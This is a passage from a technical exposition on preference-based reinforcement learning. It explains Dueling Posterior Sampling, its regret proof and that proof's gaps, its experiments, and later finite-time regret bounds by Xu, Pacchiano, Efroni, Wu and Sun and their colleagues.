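While the posterior is wide, the two draws tend to produce different policies, so the answer is informative. As the posterior narrows, the draws more often produce the same policy, and the learner stops experimenting. If the dynamics are also deterministic, identical policies produce identical trajectories, so the learner incurs the regret of both and learns nothing about utility.

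Updating the dynamics only requires adding to the Dirichlet counts. For utility, the learner has to work out which steps were responsible for a preference. This is known as the credit assignment problem, and the version of the algorithm with a regret theorem solves it by linear regression. For comparison $i$, let $x_{i1}$ list how often the first trajectory visited each of the $d = SA$ pairs, let $x_{i2}$ do the same for the second trajectory, and let $x_i = x_{i2} - x_{i1}$. The label $y_i$ is 1/2 if the person prefers the second trajectory and −1/2 otherwise. Before comparison $n$, the estimated utilities are

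$$\hat r_n = M_n^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} y_i x_i, \qquad M_n = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda \ge 1$ pulls the estimate towards zero.

In the machine example, consider three pairs in this order: running a good machine, running a worn one and repairing a worn one. The first trajectory runs the worn machine twice, so its counts are (0, 2, 0). The second repairs the machine successfully and then runs it, so its counts are (1, 0, 1). The difference is $x = (1, -2, 1)$. If the person prefers the second trajectory and $\lambda = 1$, then

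$$\hat r = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{x}{1 + x^\top x} = \frac{(1, -2, 1)}{14} \approx (0.07,\ -0.14,\ 0.07).$$

The successful repair also raises the Dirichlet parameters for repairing from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the expected probability of success from 1/3 to 1/2.

Repairing has received as much credit as running a good machine because the two occurred together, although repairing is worth nothing. Suppose the learner next compares a run of the worn machine followed by a repair, with counts (0, 1, 1), against another successful repair and run. The difference is (1, −1, 0). If the person again prefers the trajectory that repairs first, the estimate becomes exactly (1/6, −1/6, 0). Both trajectories contained one repair, so repairing cannot explain the second answer, and the regression moves the credit for repairing to running a good machine. The estimate still wrongly ranks repairing above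 running a worn machine, and only further comparisons can correct this.

The learner does not act on the estimate itself. It draws two utility vectors from a normal distribution centred on it:

$$\tilde r \sim \mathcal N\big(\hat r_n,\ \beta_n^2 M_n^{-1}\big), \qquad \beta_n = R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(M_n)^{1/2}\lambda^{-d/2}}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S_r.$$

Here $R$ measures the noise in the labels, $S_r$ bounds the length of the true utility vector, and $\delta$ is a failure probability that the designer chooses. With $\beta_n = 1$, this would be the posterior of a regression whose noise is normal with variance 1. The larger value comes from a linear regression theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori and others, which guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the estimate and the truth, measured relative to $M_n$, stays below $\beta_n$ for all $n$ simultaneously.

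### The assumptions and the theorem

The regret theorem rests on four assumptions.

1. The utility of a trajectory is the sum of the utilities of its steps.
2. The probability that the person prefers one trajectory is 1/2 plus the difference in utility. This is the linear link function, with any scaling constant absorbed into the utilities.
3. The noise in each label averages to zero, and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$.
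4. The learner knows a finite limit $S_r$ on the length of the utility vector.

The second assumption is the most restrictive. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no two trajectories may differ in utility by more than 1/2. In the machine example, two-step totals range from 0 to 10, so the utilities must be divided by 20. Running a good machine is then worth 0.5 and running a worn one 0.2, and the person prefers a successful repair and run to two worn runs with probability 0.6. With a horizon of 50, if one trajectory can take the best step every time and another the worst, the utilities of single steps can span at most 0.01. The person then prefers the better of two trajectories that differ in a single step with probability at most 0.51.

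Under the linear link, the third assumption holds with $R = 1$ because the labels take only two values and their average equals the utility difference. Under a logistic link, the average label is not a linear function of utility, so the regression has a systematic error that more data does not remove.

Under these assumptions, Novoseller and colleagues state that with probability $1-\delta$ the Bayesian regret grows at an asymptotic rate of

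$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

This rate lacks the factor of $h$ in the $hS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}$ of Osband and colleagues, who observe rewards at every step, because the utilities are rescaled. If each step has a utility between 0 and 1, two totals can differ by $h$, and the linear link requires dividing them by $2h$. Converting the regret back to the original units gives $2hS\sqrt{2AT\log A}$, which is of the same order as their rate up to the logarithm.

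### Why the policies converge

The first part of the proof shows that the learner eventually picks the best policy almost every time. It starts with the dynamics. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, once $n$ is large enough for the prior to have little influence, the sampled transition probabilities differ from the true ones by $\varepsilon$ or more in total with probability at most

$$\frac{9S^3}{2\varepsilon^2(n+1)} + (2^S - 2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/18}.$$

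This bound is explicit but loose. With six states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound falls to 0.1 only after almost a million visits to one pair. The proof shows that every reachable pair receives infinitely many visits, but it doesn't limit how many comparisons the learner needs to accumulate that many.

The argument is by contradiction. If the learner stopped visiting some state-action pair, later comparisons would contain no information about that pair's utility, so the learner's uncertainty about it would stop shrinking. The learner would then occasionally sample a utility for the pair high enough that the best policy in the sampled environment visits it. The learner would follow that policy and visit the pair again.

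Visits are enough to learn the dynamics, but learning the utilities also requires comparisons that vary in every direction that matters for choosing a policy, because the regression uses only differences between trajectories. The smallest eigenvalue of $M_n$ measures this variation. It is small if past comparisons provide little information about some weighted combination of utilities, such as the value of repairing minus the value of running a worn machine. Suppose it stayed small relative to $\beta_n^2$. The sampled utilities would remain widely spread along that combination. With a probability that does not shrink, the first sample would give the combination a large positive value and the second a large negative one. The first policy would favor what the second avoids, so their trajectories would differ in that direction. Such comparisons would make the eigenvalue grow in proportion to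 $n$, while $\beta_n^2$ grows only logarithmically, contradicting the assumption.

The comparisons never test some directions in utility space, such as adding a constant to all utilities. The proof ignores these directions because they do not change which policy is best.

There are at most $A^{Sh}$ deterministic policies, so a positive gap in value separates the optimal policies from the rest. Once the sampled dynamics and utilities are close enough to the true ones, any policy that is optimal for the sample is also truly optimal, so the probability of choosing a suboptimal policy tends to zero as the samples concentrate around the truth.

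This is enough for average regret to tend to zero, because the two policies in a comparison together lose at most 1 in the theorem's units, and the chance that either is inferior vanishes. The result holds for each fixed environment that meets the assumptions, not just on average over a prior. It gives no rate, because the proof by contradiction shows that no pair is neglected forever but does not limit how long a pair can be neglected. Novoseller and colleagues use information theory to get a rate.

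### Regret and information

A learner can afford to lose utility in a comparison if it learns enough about the best policy in return. Russo and Van Roy made this precise for bandits in 2016 with the information ratio, which Novoseller and colleagues adapt to preferences. At first they let some fixed distribution generate the first policy and count only the regret of the second. For comparison $i$, the ratio is

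$$\Gamma_i = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_i[\text{regret of the second policy}]\big)^2}{I_i\big(\pi^*;\ \text{policy, trajectories and answer}\big)}.$$

The subscript means that all expectations and probabilities are conditioned on the earlier data. The denominator is the mutual information, which is the expected decrease in the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the best policy $\pi^*$.

In a small example, one of two arms is better by 0.4, and the learner considers each equally likely to be the better one. The first choice is always arm 1. Posterior sampling makes the second choice, picking either arm with equal probability, so its expected regret is 0.2. If it picks arm 1, the person compares arm 1 with itself and the answer gives no information. If it picks arm 2, the answer is correct with probability 0.9, which reduces the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 on average. Since it picks arm 2 half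 the time, the expected information is half of that reduction, 0.184, and the ratio of squared regret to information is 0.2²/0.184, about 0.22. If the arms differ by only 0.04, the regret falls to 0.02 and the information to about 0.0016, so the ratio is about 0.25. The ratio changes little because, under the linear link, the information shrinks about as fast as the squared regret.

A limit on the ratio gives a limit on total regret. By definition, the expected regret in comparison $i$ is $\sqrt{\Gamma_i I_i}$. If $\Gamma_i$ never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

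$$\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\Gamma_i I_i} \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}[I_i]} \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, N\, H(\pi^*)}.$$

The last step holds because the learner's total information gain about the best policy cannot exceed its initial uncertainty, the entropy $H(\pi^*)$. There are at most $A^{Sh}$ policies, so $H(\pi^*)$ is at most $Sh\log A$. In the two-arm example, the entropy is 0.693 and the general bound derived below gives $\bar\Gamma = SA/2 = 1$. Over 100 comparisons, the second choice has an expected regret of at most 8.3, whereas always picking the worse arm would give a regret of 40.

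To limit the ratio, let $K$ be the number of policies and let $q_j$ be the current probability that policy $j$ is the best one. Let $m_j$ be the expected label when the second policy is $j$, and let $m_{j|k}$ be what that expectation would become if the learner found out that policy $k$ was best. Novoseller and colleagues construct a $K \times K$ matrix $B$ with entries

$$B_{jk} = \sqrt{q_j q_k}\,\big(m_{j|k} - m_j\big).$$

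Posterior sampling chooses each policy with the probability that it is the best, so the expected regret equals the trace of $B$, and the information is at least twice the sum of the squared entries of $B$. For any matrix, the square of the trace is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries, so $\Gamma_i$ is at most half the rank of $B$.

If the learner knows the dynamics, the rank is at most $SA$. Finding out that policy $k$ is best changes only the expected utilities, and choosing policy $j$ determines only the expected visit counts. Each is a list of $SA$ numbers, and the bracket is the product of the two lists. Therefore $\Gamma_i \le SA/2$, and the second policy's regret over $N$ comparisons is at most

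$$\sqrt{\tfrac{SA}{2}\cdot Sh\log A\cdot N} = S\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}AhN\log A}.$$

When the dynamics are unknown, splitting the bracket leaves extra terms, because learning which policy is best also gives information about the dynamics. Novoseller and colleagues argue that these terms vanish as the dynamics converge, so the ratio is at most $SA/2$ in the limit. They then let the algorithm choose the first policy too, and use the convergence of that policy's distribution to extend the limit to both policies. Doubling the expression above gives $S\sqrt{2AhN\log A}$. In the theorem, $T$ stands for $hN$, the number of steps taken by one of the two policies. In the paper's definition of regret, $T$ counts the steps of both, so the rate could be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

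Novoseller and colleagues note that if the dynamics were known, the bounds for a fixed first policy would hold at every finite $N$. They consider it reasonable to analyze the dynamics only in the limit, because the learner sees every transition and should learn the dynamics much faster than the utilities. This is plausible where policies reach every state easily, but in an environment like the combination lock, the learner may lack transition data for the states where it needs them.

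### Checking the proof

The objections in this subsection come from a line-by-line check of the proof, not from published criticism, and no referee has assessed them.

One problem is in the proof that the learner visits every reachable pair infinitely often. The proof requires the sampled utility of a neglected pair to exceed the other utilities by a factor of $h/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest expected number of visits to the pair that any policy achieves under the sampled dynamics. It assumes that $h/\rho$ has a maximum over all possible dynamics. However, a pair that is reachable in the true environment may be unreachable under other dynamics, so $\rho$ can be arbitrarily close to zero and $h/\rho$ has no maximum. The argument therefore needs a positive lower bound on $\rho$. It also does not account for strongly negative sampled utilities, which could make the best policy avoid the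 route to the neglected pair.

Both faults can be repaired. The neglected pair is an untried action in a state that the learner keeps visiting. Finitely many routes lead to that state, so the learner follows at least one of them infinitely often, and the sampled transition probabilities along it converge to their true, positive values. This keeps $\rho$ above a fixed level in nearly all late samples. Later comparisons never involve the neglected pair, so its utility does not affect how well the sampled utilities fit those comparisons. The learner therefore keeps drawing values for it that dwarf all the others, positive or negative, with a probability that does not shrink. The resulting policy reaches the pair, or another neglected pair on the way, often enough to complete the contradiction.

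A more serious problem is that the two halves of the proof need different algorithms. The information argument requires the learner to choose each policy with exactly its posterior probability of being best. The convergence argument uses samples widened by $\beta_n$, which do not meet this requirement. With $\delta = 0.05$, $R = 1$ and $S_r = 0.6$, $\beta_n$ is about 3.4 after the first comparison in the machine example. The sampled utility of running a good machine then has a standard deviation of about 3.2, although the true utility is 0.5 and no two trajectories can differ by more than 0.5. Setting $\beta_n$ to 1 would not produce the exact posterior either, because the labels are binary rather than normal and the linear link rules out most of the utilities a normal distribution allows.

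The proof of the $SA/2$ limit for unknown dynamics also has a gap. As the learner becomes certain of the best policy, its expected regret, the information still to be gained and every entry of $B$ all tend to zero. The proof therefore needs to show that the terms due to uncertain dynamics vanish faster than the rest of $B$, but it shows only that they vanish. The same problem arises when the first policy's distribution converges, because the proof takes the limits of regret and information separately. If the regret were $1/i$ and the information $1/i^3$, both would tend to zero while the information ratio grew like $i$. The number of comparisons needed before the limit takes effect may also depend on the environment and the data, and a bound on Bayesian regret needs some control over that number across the whole prior.

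Much of the result survives if the learner samples from the exact posterior, using the true probabilities of the binary answers and a prior confined to utilities that the linear link permits. With known dynamics, the argument about the rank of $B$ works for any first policy whose distribution depends only on past data. The learner's own first policy qualifies, so there is no need to wait for it to converge, and for every $N$

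$$\mathrm{BR}_N \le S\sqrt{2AhN\log A}.$$

This extends the remark about fixed first policies to the whole algorithm. For the machine, with three states, two actions and two steps, the bound is about $7.1\sqrt N$. The two policies together can lose at most 1 per comparison, so the bound improves on the trivial bound of $N$ after about 50 comparisons.

With unknown dynamics, we can treat every policy as a separate arm. The matrix $B$ has $K$ rows, so its rank is at most $K \le A^{Sh}$ whatever the learner knows about the dynamics, and

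$$\mathrm{BR}_N \le \sqrt{2A^{Sh}\,Sh\,N\log A}.$$

For the machine this is about $23\sqrt N$. For six states, two actions and a horizon of 20, $A^{Sh}$ is about $10^{36}$, so the bound is too large to be useful in practice. It still shows that √N regret growth is attainable when the dynamics and the utility are both unknown and preferences are the only evidence. The published proof does not establish the far smaller coefficient, or that the algorithm as specified, with widened samples, achieves the √N rate at all. The convergence of the algorithm's policies, and therefore of its average regret to zero, does not depend on the information ratio.

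Bayesian regret is an average over everything uncertain, so it is a single number, and a bound on it cannot hold "with probability $1-\delta$". The natural reading is that the average excludes a set of outcomes with total probability $\delta$, on which regret might grow linearly. The convergence result does not need this exception, because the growth of the smallest eigenvalue does not depend on the confidence theorem, and that theorem remains true for any smaller failure probability if $\beta_n$ is slightly larger. The sampled utilities therefore converge with probability 1, except in the directions that do not matter.

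### Experiments

Novoseller and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated domains, with 100 runs of each method. A program made a noisy comparison of the two trajectories' total utilities and gave the learner only the resulting preference.

| Domain | Size | Utility | Logistic noise levels c |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 states, 2 actions | Small on the left, large on the right | 10, 2, 1, 0.001 |
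| Random environments | 10 states, 5 actions | Random, with minimum 0 and mean 1 | 10, 2, 1, 0.001 |
| Mountain Car | 100 states, 3 actions | −1 per step until an underpowered car tops a hill | 100, 20, 10, 0.001 |

In the logistic model, the noise level $c$ is the inverse of the reliability $\beta$ in the link function described earlier. A trajectory that is better by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time at $c = 1$, 52 per cent at $c = 10$ and practically always at $c = 0.001$. Each domain also had a version with linear noise, the only kind the theorem covers, scaled so that all probabilities lie between 0 and 1. This scaling makes the answers much noisier. A trajectory that is better by a tenth of the largest conceivable difference wins only 55 per cent of the time.

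The tests included two other ways of assigning credit. Both place a Gaussian process prior on the utilities, under which similar state-action pairs tend to have similar utilities. One treats each trajectory's label as a noisy reading of its total utility. The other models the probability of each preference explicitly and approximates the resulting posterior with a normal distribution.

One comparison method was posterior sampling with numerical rewards at every step, which Novoseller and colleagues regard as an upper limit on what preferences can achieve. The baseline was Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo, an earlier method that also learns from preferences between trajectories. It explores by taking a random action in a fixed share of steps and assumes that the two trajectories being compared start in the same state.

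Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly outperformed this baseline and did nearly as well as the version with numerical rewards. The choice of credit assignment model made little difference, although the Gaussian process models, which lack a complete regret analysis, often did best. Beating the baseline is modest evidence for the method, since any method that never stops acting at random keeps accumulating regret. The comparison with numerical rewards is stronger evidence, because the version with numerical rewards observed a reward at every step, while Dueling Posterior Sampling received only one bit for every two trajectories.

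In RiverSwim, most versions did better with moderate noise ($c = 1$) than with almost none. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly noiseless preferences make it harder to escape the small reward on the left. This fits the earlier point that noise reveals magnitudes. If the person always prefers a small reward to nothing, the label is always 1/2, just as it is for a large reward.

The algorithm also succeeded on Mountain Car, which falls outside the theorem because its episodes end early when the car reaches the top. Every step has the same utility, so only the length of a trajectory matters. With a fixed horizon, all trajectories would tie, but with variable lengths the algorithm can learn from comparisons that each step lowers total utility.

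Novoseller and colleagues ran no tests of the exact algorithm their theorem covers. Their simulations leave out the factor $\beta_n$ because it made the learner explore too much. The linear-regression version instead samples from an ordinary regression posterior with a fixed noise variance. This is closer to the posterior sampling that the information argument requires, but it removes the widening that the convergence proof relies on. The good results therefore support the method in small simulated environments but show little about how tight the theorem's rate is.

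The simulations also used a formula, rather than a person, to generate preferences. Novoseller's doctoral thesis, *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, extends the Dueling Posterior Sampling framework to bandits with a broader class of link functions. It also reports experiments in which people wore a lower-body exoskeleton while the learner searched for the walking gait they preferred. Those experiments used two other algorithms, CoSpar and LineCoSpar, which combine pairwise preferences with improvements that users suggest.

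## Finite-time bounds for learning from preferences

The regret theorem for Dueling Posterior Sampling holds only in the limit. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) warn that the underlying estimates could take time exponential in the horizon to converge. They prove what they believe to be the first finite-time guarantees for general preference-based reinforcement learning. Later papers bound regret itself. Below, $N$ is the number of comparisons, or of episodes if the learner runs one trajectory at a time.

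### Working backwards with comparisons

Xu and colleagues bound how much data a learner needs in order to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They scale utility so that values lie between 0 and 1. They count steps and comparisons separately because human answers are usually harder to obtain than steps.

The algorithm works backward from the last step, as in backward induction. In each state it looks for the best action, given the policy already chosen for later steps. It cannot calculate values, so it uses a dueling bandit method, which finds the best of several options from noisy pairwise comparisons. To reach the state often enough, it runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an artificial reward of 1 for getting there. For each comparison, it reaches the state twice, takes a different action each time, and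 then follows the policy for later steps. A person compares the two continuations.

The proof has no unspecified burn-in because it can leave out states that no policy is likely to reach. If no policy reaches a state with probability above $\varepsilon/(2S)$, a wrong action there lowers expected return by at most that much, and wrong actions in all such states together lower it by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The learner reaches every other state often enough within a fixed number of episodes. The proof for Dueling Posterior Sampling instead relies on infinitely many visits to every reachable state-action pair.

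The version that asks fewer questions needs, up to constants,

$$\frac{h^2SA\ln(S/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons and}\ \ \frac{h^3S^2A\ln(S/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3}+\frac{h^3S^4A\,\iota^3}{\varepsilon}\ \text{steps, with}\ \ \iota=\ln\frac{SAh}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

With 20 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 5 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and all constants set to one, the bound is 600,000 comparisons and about 480 billion steps. Nearly all the steps come from the second term, and the first term exceeds it only when $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.002. Another version of the algorithm divides the first term by roughly $h/\varepsilon$. In this example, that barely reduces the number of steps, and the comparisons rise to about 4 million.

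A learner can turn a guarantee about the final policy into a regret bound by learning for $m$ episodes and then following the resulting policy. If $m$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives regret of order $N^{2/3}$, by the same balancing as in a hard partial monitoring game. Xu and colleagues leave better regret bounds to future work.

They assume that a policy with a higher value wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. The linear link implies this, but a person who compares trajectories without error can violate it. In their example, policy A yields 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.01 otherwise, policy B always yields 0.02, and policy C yields 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B beats A in 80 per cent of comparisons, C beats B in 60 per cent, and A beats C in 52 per cent, even though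 C has the highest value, 0.3, and A has a value of only 0.208. A logistic link with very little noise produces the same cycle.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with Dueling Posterior Sampling and Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo in a 4 × 4 grid world and in random environments with 20 states. Over 32 runs with logistic noise, their method found better policies than the other two in both settings. Its lead exceeded two standard deviations in the random environments, and it nearly always found the optimal policy in the grid world when answers were almost noiseless. It did only about as well as the others in the grid world with very noisy linear preferences, under which the best path beats the worst at most 50.7 per cent of the time.

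The comparison is somewhat tilted towards the new method. Xu and colleagues tuned its settings but left the other methods at their defaults, and they judged final policies, whereas Dueling Posterior Sampling is designed for low regret. The tests also provide little evidence about the bounds, because they ran for at most 160 episodes and used a simpler exploration method than the one in the theorem.

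### How errors in the dynamics enter a comparison

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, bound regret directly. They describe each trajectory $\tau$ by a known list of $d$ features $\phi(\tau)$, and its utility is $\phi(\tau)\cdot w$ for an unknown vector $w$. The features can be visit counts, in which case $d = SA$, but they can also describe the trajectory as a whole. The person answers according to a logistic link. With unknown dynamics, their regret grows at most like

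$$\kappa d\sqrt{N} + h^2\sqrt{SAdN} + h^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdN},$$

up to logarithms, for all $N$ simultaneously with probability at least $1-15\delta$. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the link function. The first term comes from learning the utility and the other two from learning the dynamics. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller bound, but the derivation in its appendix supports this one.)

The proof charges each comparison for the errors in the dynamics at their current size instead of waiting for them to become negligible. Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the average features of policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics, and $\hat\phi(\pi)$ its average features under the observed transition frequencies. Suppose that after $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by at most $c/\sqrt n$ in total, and that every trajectory's utility lies between $-\eta$ and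 $\eta$. Correcting the dynamics at one step then changes the expected utility by at most $c\eta/\sqrt n$. Correcting them one step after another gives

$$\big|\hat\phi(\pi)\cdot w - \phi(\pi)\cdot w\big| \le b(\pi), \qquad b(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\min\left(2\eta,\ \frac{c\,\eta}{\sqrt{n(s_j,a_j)}}\right)\right].$$

The expectation uses the observed frequencies, so the learner can calculate the margin $b(\pi)$. In the machine example, with $c = 1$ and $\eta = 10$, the plan of repairing and then running has a margin of 2.5 after 16 repairs and 0.25 after 1,600. If the learner also knows the utility of running a good machine only to within 1, and repair succeeds with probability 0.8, the plan's value is uncertain by a further 0.8.

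The uncertainty about a comparison of two policies combines both sources:

$$U(\pi,\pi') = \gamma\,\big\|\hat\phi(\pi)-\hat\phi(\pi')\big\|_{M^{-1}} + b(\pi) + b(\pi').$$

Here $\|x\|_{M^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top M^{-1}x}$ is large when past comparisons give little information about the direction $x$, and $\gamma$ is large enough for the first term to cover the error in the estimated utilities $\hat w$. A policy stays a candidate if no other policy's estimated value exceeds its own by more than $U$. With high probability, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ always stays a candidate. The learner runs the pair of candidates $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with the largest $U$.

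This choice limits the regret. Because $\pi_1$ is a candidate, its estimated value is at most $U(\pi^*,\pi_1)$ below that of $\pi^*$. The estimated difference is itself wrong by at most $U(\pi^*,\pi_1)$, so

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_1) \le 2\,U(\pi^*,\pi_1) \le 2\,U(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The second inequality holds because the learner chose the most uncertain pair. The same argument applies to $\pi_2$. The learner can therefore lose a lot only in comparisons it is still uncertain about, and running those comparisons reduces the uncertainty.

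It remains to add up $U$ over $N$ comparisons. The margins $b$ add up like $1/\sqrt n$ over visits, as in the proof for observed rewards, and give a total of order $\sqrt N$. The norms also add up to order $\sqrt{dN}$, but $\gamma$ multiplies them, and it has to allow for a second effect of uncertain dynamics. The learner builds $M$ from the features it predicted for earlier policies, whereas the answers concerned the trajectories that actually occurred. Covering this mismatch requires adding up the squares of the old margins. Each square is of order $1/n$, so the total grows only logarithmically. Over a million visits to one pair, the sum of $1/\sqrt n$ is about 2,000, but the sum of $1/n$ is only 14.4. The bound on $\gamma$ is therefore of order

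$$\kappa\sqrt d + h^2\sqrt{SA} + h^{3/2}S\sqrt A,$$

and multiplying by $\sqrt{dN}$ gives the theorem. Every inequality holds at finite $N$.

The published argument differs only in its margin, which it starts from for a single fixed policy and extends to $A^S$ policies. This count omits policies that depend on the time step or on earlier events, although the benchmark includes them. The margin above covers all policies at once without raising the order of the bound.

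*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) also analyzes trajectories using estimated dynamics. It reports that computing a trajectory's utility with estimated transition probabilities adds no leading term to the regret bound.

An explicit bound can still be uninformative until the number of comparisons is very large. Pacchiano and colleagues state all the constants in their bound for known dynamics. For the machine, with total utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, their bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about a billion comparisons. The Bayesian bound of $7.1\sqrt N$ derived earlier for the same machine, with known dynamics and a linear link, does so after about 50. The two bounds differ in the type of regret and in the link, but most of the gap comes from the constants.

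### Planning that a computer can carry out

Choosing the most uncertain pair of candidates requires a search over policies, and even the earlier six-state problem has about $10^{36}$ of them. Backward induction cannot shorten the search, because the uncertainty about a total is not the sum of the uncertainties about its parts. For example, a learner that has seen many totals for cutting followed by polishing can estimate the sum accurately, even if it cannot estimate either part.

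*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) extends the approach to general function classes. Its algorithm fits the dynamics and the preference probabilities by least squares, keeps a set of nearly optimal policies, and runs the pair of them that explores most. The paper also proves a lower bound for the linear case. Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that such methods are intractable even with a small table of states and actions.

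Random sampling avoids the difficulty. If the learner draws one complete utility vector, with errors correlated as the data imply, every step has a definite utility and backward induction works again. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, use this method for a learner that sees the total utility of each trajectory. They estimate the utilities by regression on the observed visits, so errors in the dynamics do not distort the estimate, and then add random noise. For the dynamics, they add a fixed bonus of about $h/\sqrt n$ to each state-action pair. These bonuses add up over steps, so backward induction can handle them.

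When $SA \ge h$, the resulting regret is of order $h^{3/2}S^2A^{3/2}\sqrt N$ in every environment, with high probability. Posterior sampling with a reward at every step has a Bayesian regret bound of order $h^{3/2}S\sqrt{AN}$. Observing only total rewards therefore multiplies the proven rate by $SA$, which is 12 in a problem the size of RiverSwim. Efroni and colleagues attribute a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$ to sampling, which they needed to make the method tractable. They do not know whether a better method could remove this factor.

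The proof also requires a lot of exploration. With six states, two actions, 20 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampled utility of each pair has a standard deviation of about 35 in the first episode, although the true utilities lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\beta_n$ in Dueling Posterior Sampling has a similar effect.

Drawing the noise is the slowest part of each episode, taking about $(SA)^3$ operations. A variant recomputes the estimates only when the determinant of the data matrix has grown by a set factor. With a factor of two, it recomputes them at most about 250 times in a million episodes of the same problem, and the regret bound has the same order as before.

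Other results concern feedback that carries less information than a total. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret for a learner that receives one binary label per episode, such as "good" or "bad". *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the same sample complexity guarantee for preferences as for totals. Its algorithm needs a modified loss for preferences, because comparisons determine only differences in utility and the learner could otherwise overestimate the best achievable value.

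Wu and Sun use random sampling to learn from preferences. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which transition probabilities and utilities are linear in known features of each state-action pair, with the tabular case as a special case. Their algorithm adds noise to the estimated utilities and the estimated value of the next state, then computes a policy by backward induction. They describe it as the first method for learning from preferences, even in the tabular case, to combine sublinear worst-case regret with efficient computation.

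The algorithm compares each new policy with the one from the previous episode. Each policy therefore runs twice, which roughly doubles the total regret compared with running each policy once. Two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy settles, so comparing consecutive policies remains informative for longer.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Wu and Sun also count how many preferences the learner requests. They observe that InstructGPT, a language model, was trained with only about 30,000 instances of human feedback. That is a twentieth of the comparisons in the 20-state calculation above. Their learner runs two policies in every round but requests a preference only if it cannot predict the answer. It draws two utility vectors from its current distribution, uses each to calculate the difference in utility between the two policies' trajectories, and requests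 a preference if the two results are, on average, more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ apart.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off between regret and questions. For normally distributed draws, the average gap is 1.13 times the standard deviation of the predicted difference. Suppose this standard deviation is $1/\sqrt m$ after $m$ answers about one kind of comparison. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner stops asking after about 127 answers, and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples that number. But the learner can make an error of about $\varepsilon$ each time it doesn't ask, so regret may contain a term of order $\varepsilon N$. Over a million rounds, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means about 13,000 questions for each independent direction in utility space and a regret term of 10,000. Reducing that term to $\sqrt N = 1{,}000$ would take more questions than there are rounds. Wu and Sun prove that their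 algorithm's trade-off is nearly optimal.

Their second algorithm is the closest successor to Dueling Posterior Sampling. It puts separate priors on the dynamics and the utility, samples both from their posteriors, and allows nonlinear models. It has bounds on both Bayesian regret and the expected number of questions. These bounds require both classes of models to have a small eluder dimension, which roughly limits how often a model that fits all earlier data can still be wrong about new data. The algorithm also needs a procedure for computing the posteriors, which may be hard to provide for complicated models.

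The table lists the main results, without constants or logarithms. "Regret" without further description means regret in each environment, with high probability.

| Result | Feedback | Dynamics | Link function | Guarantee | Bound | Can it be run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, fewer comparisons | Preferences | Unknown | Better policy wins more often | Policy within ε of the best | $h^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | Yes |
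| Xu and colleagues, fewer steps | Preferences | Unknown | Better policy wins more often | Policy within ε of the best | $hS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons | Yes |
| Efroni and colleagues, optimism | Totals | Known | Not needed | Regret | $hSA\sqrt N$ | No |
| Efroni and colleagues, sampling | Totals | Unknown | Not needed | Regret | $h^{3/2}S^2A^{3/2}\sqrt N$ | Yes |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Preferences | Known | Logistic | Regret | $\kappa d\sqrt N$ | No |
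| Pacchiano and colleagues | Preferences | Unknown | Logistic | Regret | $\kappa d\sqrt N + h^2\sqrt{SAdN} + h^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdN}$ | No |
| *Human-in-the-loop* | Preferences | Unknown, general | Learned from data | Worst-case regret | Sublinear | No |
| Wu and Sun, linear | Preferences on request | Unknown, linear | Smooth and increasing | Worst-case regret and questions | Sublinear regret | Yes |
| Wu and Sun, posterior sampling | Preferences on request | Unknown, general | Smooth and increasing | Bayesian regret and expected questions | Near-optimal trade-off | If posteriors can be computed |

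### The price of reliable answers

The constant $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the link function's smallest slope. Where the slope is small, a large change in utility hardly changes the probability of an answer, so the learner needs many answers to detect it. For the logistic link, if two trajectories can differ in utility by up to $D$,

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{D} + e^{-D}.$$

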